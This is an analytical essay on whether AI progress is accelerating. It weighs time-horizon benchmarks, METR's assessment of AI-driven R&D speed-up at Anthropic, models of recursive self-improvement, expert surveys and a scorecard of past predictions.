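| Hyperbola | Growth like $e^{1/(t^*-t)}$, with a vertical asymptote at $t^*$ |

A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so the researchers tested how well each curve predicted later results. They fitted it to the results of the first few AI models, predicted the results of models released over the next six months, and measured the error. They then added one more model and repeated the process, continuing up to the latest release. They also ran the analysis on four versions of the data, such as one with only record-breaking models and one with only the largest companies' main releases, and reached the same broad conclusions.

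Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. On those three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer, and OpenAI released the first, o1, in late 2024. The trend broke with these models, which started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

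The result is less decisive about a hyperbola. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well as the two lines, so the researchers could not determine the growth rate. They also did not test an ordinary hyperbola for the time horizon. On a logarithmic scale it would appear as $-\ln(t^*-t)$, which bends upwards much more gently than the hyperbola they tried and is therefore harder to tell from a straight line. As with the three curves compared earlier, a few years of data may not be enough to distinguish the two.

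Epoch AI's own results also differ somewhat on when the break happened. The change in the ECI dates from April 2024, several months before o1. A fitted date can be too early, because a line that can bend but not jump has to steepen before a jump in the data to match it. Something else may also have sped up progress before o1. Companies were also using more computing power for each answer and training models more heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Because these changes came within a few months of each other, the study can't separate their effects.

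Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the results best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, so recent training may have prepared them less well for it. But the researchers had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so they could easily have missed a break in the trend.

### Was there another break in 2026?

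Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared two months after Opus 4.6 and seemed far more capable. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that outside estimates put it close to the existing ECI trend, while Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. A company can train one much larger model early, but it can't keep increasing model size at that rate.

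Todd proposed testing whether the leap was real by checking whether Mythos could manage tasks of about six hours with 80 per cent success. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the measured figure was four hours. That was less than Todd expected, but still about four times the figure for Opus 4.6.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. He bases his case for continuing acceleration on unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic includes such models in its internal index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than the 14 points a year in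 Epoch AI's version. The public evidence for a second break is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the one in 2024.

### When a test runs out of long tasks

The time horizon has no maximum score, but the length of METR's tasks limits what it can measure. In early 2026 the hardest tasks took people about 30 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of these, and its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. A true value of 8 hours would put the model below the recent trend, and 20 would put it well above.

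METR estimates how long many of its longer tasks take, because timing people on them is expensive and few good programmers can take a month away from their jobs. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 set, it had timed people on only five. If its estimates for the others were twice the true times, the best models would appear able to complete tasks up to twice as long as they really can.

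Changing the tasks also changes the trend. For its January update, METR recalculated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured and warned that growth rates from the old and new sets are not directly comparable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks much longer than any in the earlier set. METR could hardly have measured GPT-6 Astra without them, but they may account for some of the apparent growth since the spring.

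### Half the time, on tasks that are easy to check

In Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the main complaint is that succeeding half the time is a low standard, and that nobody had published horizons for 95 or 99 per cent. METR's curve allows a rough estimate. It implies that the odds of success on a task of length $t$ are

$$\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^k,$$

where $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon and $k$ measures how quickly success falls off. With horizons of 16 hours at 50 per cent and 4 hours at 80 per cent, where the odds are 4 to 1, $k$ is 1 for Mythos. It would then succeed 95 per cent of the time on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes. Marcus is right that the headline figure exaggerates what people can safely delegate. But if $k$ stays the same, all these horizons double at the same pace, so a stricter standard delays the trend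 without slowing it.

The kind of task tested is a larger problem. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's original tasks could be marked automatically, involved no other people or AI agents, and rarely penalized mistakes. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks because a computer can check thousands of attempts without human help. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy.

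METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models' judgement lags behind their coding, but a single round of tests can't show whether it is improving more slowly.

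OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates from internal records that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. If we place each result at the middle of its time range and fit a curve like METR's to the two points for each month, the 50 per cent horizon rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. That is only somewhat slower than on METR's tasks. By the same calculation, the 80 per cent horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. Naam, who adjusts for ambiguous and impossible tasks, also arrives at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, and about nine for Google.

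The gap in level arises partly because METR times generally skilled programmers. An expert who already knows the field can be up to ten times as fast, which could explain much of the difference between two hours and a working week. The slow growth at 80 per cent is harder to dismiss, but two success rates provide little evidence for estimating a horizon measured in minutes, and OpenAI's staff may have given their agents harder work as the agents improved.

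### From 16 hours to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times Mythos's 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours. Reaching it would take almost exactly seven doublings. The next table projects the horizon from there under three assumptions about doubling time. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

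| Horizon | 7 months a doubling | 4 months a doubling | 4 months at first, then shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 9 months | 5.3 months | 5.2 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 24 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 49 months | 28 months | 21 months |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 40 months |

The first two projections stay finite at every date, although the faster one reaches tasks that take a working year 21 months earlier. The third becomes infinite at month 40, by which time the steady four-month trend has reached tasks of about eight working years. Yet the third projection reaches tasks of a working week only about three days before the four-month trend does.

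Many people expect the horizon to behave like the last column eventually. As Todd explains the argument, an AI that has learnt to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. One of his readers objected that this isn't true of people, since doing well on tasks of a few weeks doesn't make a junior programmer ready to direct a large project for years. The objection is a good one if long projects require different skills, such as deciding what to build, and not just more of the same. METR's tasks provide little evidence about whether they do, because most come with a clear goal.

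### Steady growth with sudden effects

Noah Smith argued on Noahpinion in November 2026 that people worry too much about which of these curves is right. He points out that nobody counts AI's enormous progress in mathematics since 2023 as an intelligence explosion. He thinks a technology usually has little effect until it becomes useful enough to be worth adopting, and that its effect on productivity is then fast and soon over. He cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines, and describes the result as many small, local singularities.

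The first step of the argument is sound, since one ordinary doubling can make a machine cheaper than a person. But whether society notices an abrupt change depends on how many jobs have their thresholds close together. Suppose AI takes over each of 100 occupations once it can reliably complete tasks of a certain length, and these threshold lengths are spread evenly over the eleven doublings between one hour and 2,000 hours. If the length AI can handle doubles every four months, it takes over two or three occupations a month for nearly four years. If half of the occupations instead have thresholds between 30 and 60 hours, AI takes over those 50 in four months. AI improves at the same rate in both cases, and no benchmark measures where the thresholds are.

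During electrification, a single factory could gain quickly from small motors, but factories adopted them at different times, which spread the gains over decades. AI may spread just as unevenly. Noahpinion itself observed in an earlier post that daily life had changed little and that AI had not significantly disrupted employment. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes companies hesitating to hand over work that AI can already do, and this hesitation spreads adoption out further.

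Smith's best examples so far are mathematics and programming, where people can easily check the machine's results and so don't need to trust it. To predict a historical discontinuity from steady growth, he would need evidence that many other important kinds of work will cross their thresholds within a few years of each other.

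## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Speeding up AI research, unlike speeding up other work, brings forward the improvements that would let machines take over the rest. The best way to measure how much AI speeds up this research is a controlled experiment. METR has run two with programmers, who do much of the work in AI research, but both used open-source projects rather than the internal work of AI companies.

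### Two trials with programmers

In the first trial, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could, yet afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of the same programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

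| Group | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19 per cent longer | 2 to 39 per cent longer |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 18 per cent shorter | 38 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer |
| Second trial, new programmers | 4 per cent shorter | 15 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero effect. But METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI.

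Withholding a few tasks from a trial can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to two hours but doesn't help with the others. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 60, saving 40 per cent. If the programmer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six take 60 hours by hand and 52 with AI, so the trial finds a saving of only 13 per cent.

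METR also had trouble measuring time, because some programmers started another task while an AI agent worked on the first. It calls the results very weak evidence for how much AI's effect has changed. The first trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed, which most of the figures from inside AI companies depend on.

### What people at AI companies report

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. On average, they estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial.

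Anthropic has published higher figures. *When AI Builds Itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, with Claude writing much of it. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

In July METR published a model of what eight times as much code would imply for researchers. AI might have made coding at least 23 times faster while extra code had little value, so researchers used the time they saved for other work. Or the speed-up might have been smaller and the extra code more valuable. In either case the model gives an overall gain of more than twofold. This estimate assumes the eightfold figure is meaningful, and it would be too high if Claude writes longer programs than people would for the same job.

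Staff surveys give the largest but least reliable estimates. When Anthropic published a fourfold productivity gain for an earlier model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question staff had answered and how long they had spent on it. METR had similar doubts about another Anthropic survey, including about its sample size and wording. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model were reporting a gain of about 12 times, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These answers came from quick Slack polls. Even an accurate answer would describe only one person's speedup, which can be larger than the company's.

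Anthropic also estimates that the share of its research led by Claude, with people supervising, rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter in August, though it used its own models to make the ratings. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.33 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

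### Naam's case for a weak loop

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, argued in September 2026 that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Suppose a loop just sustains itself when each improvement leads to another of the same size. In a loop 5 to 10 times weaker, each improvement leads to another a tenth to a fifth its size. If people improve a model by 10 points, AI adds 1 to 2 points in the next round, 0.1 to 0.4 in the round after that, and so on, for a total of 11.1 to 12.5 points. AI would contribute usefully, but progress would die away soon after people stopped working on the model.

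Naam relied on OpenAI's records of how often its agents succeed at real research tasks. In the first set, covering January to July 2026, he judged the success rate to be roughly flat. OpenAI's revised November figures show the rate doubling on tasks of two to four hours, so his reading now looks too pessimistic for tasks at which AI succeeds about half the time.

Naam has since put more weight on the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. Estimates of this length based on benchmarks are 33 times what he finds at OpenAI and 41 times what he finds at Google. The companies' researchers are more expert than the programmers whose work METR times, but that explains at most a factor of ten, leaving at least a factor of three or four unexplained.

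An unreliable agent can still save a lot of time. Suppose a job takes a researcher an hour, and handing it to an AI and checking the result takes five minutes. If the AI succeeds half the time, the job takes 35 minutes on average, because the researcher has to do it by hand the other half of the time. That is 1.7 times as fast. If the AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the average is 17 minutes, or 3.5 times as fast. But if the AI did ten such jobs in a row with nobody checking, all ten would succeed only 0.1 per cent of the time at the 50 per cent success rate, and 11 per cent of the time at the 80 per cent rate. Naam's data are therefore good evidence that AI can't yet run research by itself, but much weaker evidence about how much it speeds up researchers.

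### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined how fast Anthropic as a whole was progressing for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 staff and saw scores for unreleased models and data on algorithms, training compute and staffing. Their best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

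The main public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's internal capability index (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Anthropic's use of compute was growing, but no faster than before.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, for example, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the increase, and so for 40 per cent of all current progress. People, chips and everything else would account for the other 60 per cent.

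That share can also be roughly compared with Naam's estimate. Once the simple loop has settled down, the fraction of each improvement that comes back equals the share of all progress that AI causes. METR's central guess gives 40 per cent, compared with Naam's 10 to 20. METR's figure drops to 18 per cent, within Naam's range, if the rate has risen only 1.3-fold, and rises to 53 per cent if the rate has tripled. None of these loops would sustain itself. But METR's figures come from a single year, so we can't tell from them whether the loop has settled down or is still getting stronger.

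METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Researchers told METR that AI was mostly assisting people and could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself.

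Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster, and he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

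Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. That makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation for the result, but it doesn't let anyone else check the evidence.

Anthropic's statements have moved towards METR's estimate. The company's policy requires stronger security once AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that the speed-up was below that level, but in the private version of the report it allowed that the speed-up might be above it, according to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic later confirmed in a stock-market filing that it had crossed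 the threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). The company had mixed incentives, because investors may like to hear about rapid progress but crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to expensive precautions.

### Other ways to read the scores

METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on how one draws the lines. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Some readers have redrawn the chart.

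| Method | Recent rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| METR's other methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| A jump with Mythos, then a new rate (Ord) | 1.4 |
| A jump with Mythos, then a new rate (a LessWrong user) | 1.63 |

Toby Ord, like Todd, suspects that Mythos's unusually large training run caused a one-off jump. In the chart discussed in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), the index has recently been rising by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If the larger model accounts for 8 of those 29 points, the other 21 are only 1.4 times the earlier rate. METR's finding about training compute may not fully address this possibility, because a company can keep its total compute on trend and still put more of it into one model.

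Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, replied that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That is a fair defence of METR, but it means outsiders are arguing about the weaker evidence.

Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may instead have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 20 points a year, then 29 points a year is an acceleration of 1.45 times rather than 1.9. Naam thinks much of the company's gain came from catching up with its rivals, which can't continue once a company is in front. METR mentions this possibility, but also suggests that other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result, but was convinced after checking it with public data.

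The tests are also limited, because they consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models have reached the top scores on more and more of them. Messier work may have sped up less, but 80,000 Hours points out that it may also have sped up more, since AI's scores on mathematics tests have hardly accelerated even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

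I estimate that the acceleration is a factor of 1.4 to 2, and that AI is responsible for a large part of it. A break in the trend is still possible at the lower figure.

### Why researchers would need to be ten times as fast

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more, and Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is a METR researcher, but she did not work on the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

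She begins with the fact that progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute half and compute is still growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total rate of progress, because compute contributes only 0.5 of the new total of 2 and software has to contribute the other 1.5. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

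Researchers also need compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, research effort is the square root of researchers' labour multiplied by the square root of experiment compute. Tripling the effort without extra compute therefore requires labour to become nine times as productive. Cotra widens this to a range of four to nine times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

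Cotra notes that a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report. But the staff polls are weak evidence and many of her inputs are assumptions, so the agreement means less than it seems to. A reader who finds a tenfold gain implausible, because AI still fails at many short tasks, could equally take the calculation as a reason to doubt the doubled rate.

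If she is right, though, researchers must be able to substitute for compute more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 allows, since at that value even unlimited researchers would only double research effort. Davidson (2026) concludes similarly in *Updates from METR report* that METR's result rules out the strictest versions of the bottleneck argument, but that compute could still become a limit later.

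Davidson also points out that part of the recent progress may have come from reinforcement learning, which made improvements easier to find. The more of the progress this explains, the less is left to attribute to AI speeding up researchers.

### A faster rate and a rising rate

An intelligence explosion requires the rate of progress to keep rising as each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. A single doubling of the rate is a trend break but doesn't meet that condition. The table shows two invented companies that had each been gaining 8 points on a capability index every six months. It starts when both begin using AI in their research.

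| Months since the change | Company A: gain | Company A: total | Company B: gain | Company B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| 12 | 16 | 32 | 18 | 32 |
| 18 | 16 | 48 | 24 | 56 |
| 24 | 16 | 64 | 31 | 87 |
| 30 | 16 | 80 | 40 | 127 |
| 36 | 16 | 96 | 52 | 179 |

After a year both companies have gained 32 points, twice their previous annual gain, so comparing that year with earlier ones would give the same result for each. But Company A's rate has doubled once and stayed there, while Company B's rises by about 30 per cent every round and is six and a half times the old rate by the end of the third year. In the first half of that first year, Company B gains 2 points less than Company A, and in the second half 2 points more, differences that ordinary noise in benchmark scores could easily hide. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* warns forecasters that small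 changes in acceleration lead to dramatic differences in timing.

METR's study covers about one year of faster progress, which is too little to distinguish these cases. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, but its public evidence is much stronger for a doubled rate than for a rising one. Even Company B's progress has no vertical asymptote, because each round always takes six months.

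Because ideas get harder to find, Company A can't sustain its faster pace with a single boost to its researchers. Suppose returns to research are exactly 1 and AI permanently multiplies research effort by ten. Software eventually becomes ten times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, and its growth then returns to the old rate. For software to keep improving three times as fast, research effort must also grow three times as fast. If it used to double every year, it would have to grow eightfold every year. Anthropic can't hire people at that rate, so to match Company A it would need AI to help more each year.

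If the rate of progress doubled and then held steady for several years, that would be evidence of a fairly strong feedback loop, but not of an explosion. METR's report convinced Davidson that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but made him only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research consists mainly of small, separate improvements. If he is right, persistent AI could speed it up as suddenly as it has sped up mathematics.

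According to 80,000 Hours, an Anthropic researcher told METR that people were finding promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This works when trying an idea takes few resources.

The comparison with mathematics is weakest on the cost of checking ideas. Suppose one idea in 100 is good. If a computer can check a proof for $1, finding a good one costs about $100. If testing a new way to train a model takes $10,000 of compute, each success costs $1 million, however cheaply AI produces the ideas. Researchers can lower the cost by testing on small models first, but some improvements work only on large ones.

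Patel's argument is therefore convincing for parts of AI research such as making code run faster, where an agent can check its own work in minutes, but much less so for decisions about a large training run, which a company can make only a few times a year. This is consistent with METR's finding that AI was not yet making the most important contributions to training on its own, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

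### What could settle the matter in 2027

How fast Anthropic's index rises in 2027 is the most direct test. A rate near 29 points a year would mean the doubling had lasted, while 40 or more would suggest Company B. A fall towards 20 would support Ord's view that Mythos brought a one-off jump, and would also fit Naam's weak loop.

Anthropic's precautions could make this test harder to interpret. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company has postponed its next large training run from November to January at the earliest. Slower progress in 2027 could therefore result from the delay rather than from a weak feedback loop. To distinguish the two, Anthropic would have to publish when it trained each model and how much compute it used, as well as the score.

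The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. If the newest AI is responsible for much of the speed-up, researchers should get noticeably more done once the wait is over. Two weeks is too short to affect a benchmark, but the company could count completed experiments before and after that point, and repeat the comparison with each new frontier model. Staff could distort the count by saving up work for the new model.

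OpenAI's records offer a test of Naam's argument. If the 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes doubles every four months, it will reach about two hours by October 2027. If it keeps growing as slowly as it did between March and October 2026, it will reach about 23 minutes by then.

Patel's argument could be assessed with a list of the changes that went into a company's next large model, showing which ones AI found with little help and how much each improved the model. If many came from AI and still worked in the full training run, AI research would be more like mathematics than the cost of checking changes suggests.

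These tests could produce conflicting results. Anthropic's index might rise by 40 points a year while OpenAI's agents still fail one in five 23-minute tasks. Progress would then depend on AI that is an excellent assistant but needs constant checking, and the number of people available to check it would become the next bottleneck.

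## Expert surveys and the record of past predictions

Until tests like these give results, many people rely on what AI researchers expect. AI Impacts runs the longest series of surveys of these researchers, and has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Journalists usually quote the year in which the researchers expect human-level AI. That year has little bearing on whether there will be a discontinuity, because AI could reach human level slowly and then keep improving at the same pace. But a few of the survey questions are about explosive progress.

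### Three questions about an explosion

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 299 researchers chose a range for how likely it was that an argument about AI and technological progress was broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the answers to the same question from 2016.

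| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Researchers in 2016 (per cent) | Researchers in 2023 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 81–100 per cent | 12 | 9 |
| 61–80 per cent | 17 | 20 |
| 41–60 per cent | 21 | 24 |
| 21–40 per cent | 24 | 24 |
| 0–20 per cent | 26 | 23 |

The average answer, using the midpoint of each range, was 43 per cent in 2016 and 44 per cent in 2023. Over the same period, the year by which researchers gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving moved from 2061 to 2047. Because of language models, researchers expected human-level AI sooner, but their opinion of what would follow hardly changed.

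The speed-up in the question would break the trend by much more than the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic, because it covers all technology. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, reports that 53 per cent of respondents thought an intelligence explosion at least 50 per cent likely, but that figure includes everyone who chose a range starting at 41 per cent or higher. The true share is between 29 and 53 per cent. The argument also applies only if AI does nearly all research. Someone who thinks the argument has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and that AI has a 40 per cent chance of ever doing nearly all research, should give this kind of explosion only a 20 per cent chance.

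Other researchers were asked to assume that human-level AI already existed. Their median estimate was a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast, within two years, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. For a tenfold increase in two years, the pace of progress would have to more than triple each year. Over thirty years, it would need to rise by only 8 per cent a year. A third group gave a 10 per cent chance of machines vastly better than people at every profession within two years, and 60 per cent within thirty. The typical respondent therefore expected an enormous change but not a sudden one.

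### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey of researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and 2,052 replied, of whom 1,580 remained after it removed those invited by mistake. The forecast date for an even chance of human-level AI had moved another five years closer, to 2042.

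But that date comes from only one way of asking the question. The survey defines human-level AI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the organizers asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. Taken literally, the difference makes little sense, because a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The gap was about a century in 2022, 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in the latest survey. AI Impacts is not sure what causes it. Readers will get very different impressions of what researchers believe depending on which date a headline gives.

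The 2042 date does not represent a consensus either. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. Suppose one researcher is certain that human-level AI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain that it will arrive in 2070. The average curve reaches 50 per cent in 2030 and stays there until 2070, so the "even chance" date is 2030, which the second researcher considers impossible.

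The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only a tenth of those invited replied and researchers at the leading companies probably took part less, since they now publish less at these conferences. Their under-representation may matter a lot, because their views seem to differ from those of academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Participants agreed that recursive improvement was possible, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies were. Company staff know more about unreleased models but also have more money at stake, so the interviews can't show which group is better placed to judge.

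In a more recent poll, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2 per cent of them (27 people) thought recursive self-improvement already existed. With a sample this small, chance alone could move the figure by 8 or 9 percentage points either way. Respondents may also have interpreted the term differently. Some may have had in mind AI that helps to build its successor, which clearly exists, and others a system that needs hardly any human help, which METR did not find at Anthropic.

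### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's survey from April and May. Assuming that AI better than a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation arrives this century, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

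The panel expects large effects sooner than that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert thought AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That would change society a great deal, but in a way that has happened before. But the experts disagree widely. A quarter of them gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 per cent.

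Even the people who write a survey question can misinterpret the answers. In 2025 FRI described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks, and reported that the average expert gave it a 23 per cent chance. But FRI had asked the experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick that scenario as the closest to reality. An expert could therefore answer 23 per cent while being certain that most of the panel would pick a slower scenario. FRI corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

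METR (2025) and FRI asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate if AI systems achieved particular results in tests. This kind of question is more useful because researchers can check the forecasts once the systems have been tested, and can learn which measurements would change people's minds. Eighteen people are too few to represent anyone else, but a larger group could answer the same questions.

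A survey can't show how good its respondents' judgement is. Weather forecasters find out daily whether they were right, but nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so respondents have had no similar feedback. Conference authors are experts on making AI work, but whether all technological progress becomes ten times as fast also depends on factories, clinical trials and the law. The only direct check on anyone's judgement is how earlier predictions turned out.

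### Scoring old predictions by one rule

The table below scores every forecaster by the same rule. It treats each prediction as a claim that something will or will not have happened by a certain date, and counts any probability above 50 per cent as a "will". A claim stays open until its date passes or events settle it, and is then marked right or wrong, with no partial credit for near misses.

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* includes a prediction Elon Musk made in late 2024. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and their median answer was 2035.

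| Forecaster | Claim | By | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine exists | 2000 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | A computer beats the world chess champion | 2000 | Right (1997) |
| Vinge, 1993 | No superhuman intelligence yet | 2005 | Right |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence exists | 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | People dictate most text to computers | 2009 | Wrong |
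| Kurzweil, 1999 | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain | 2023 | Wrong |
| Musk, 2024 | AI is more intelligent than any single person | 2025 | Wrong |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | No human-level AI | 2045 | Open |
| Modis, 2012 | Chips never hold eight times as many transistors | Any date | Wrong |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021 | No AI scores above 13 per cent on MATH | June 2022 | Wrong (50 per cent) |
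| Superforecasters, 2022 | No AI reaches Olympiad gold | 2025 | Wrong |

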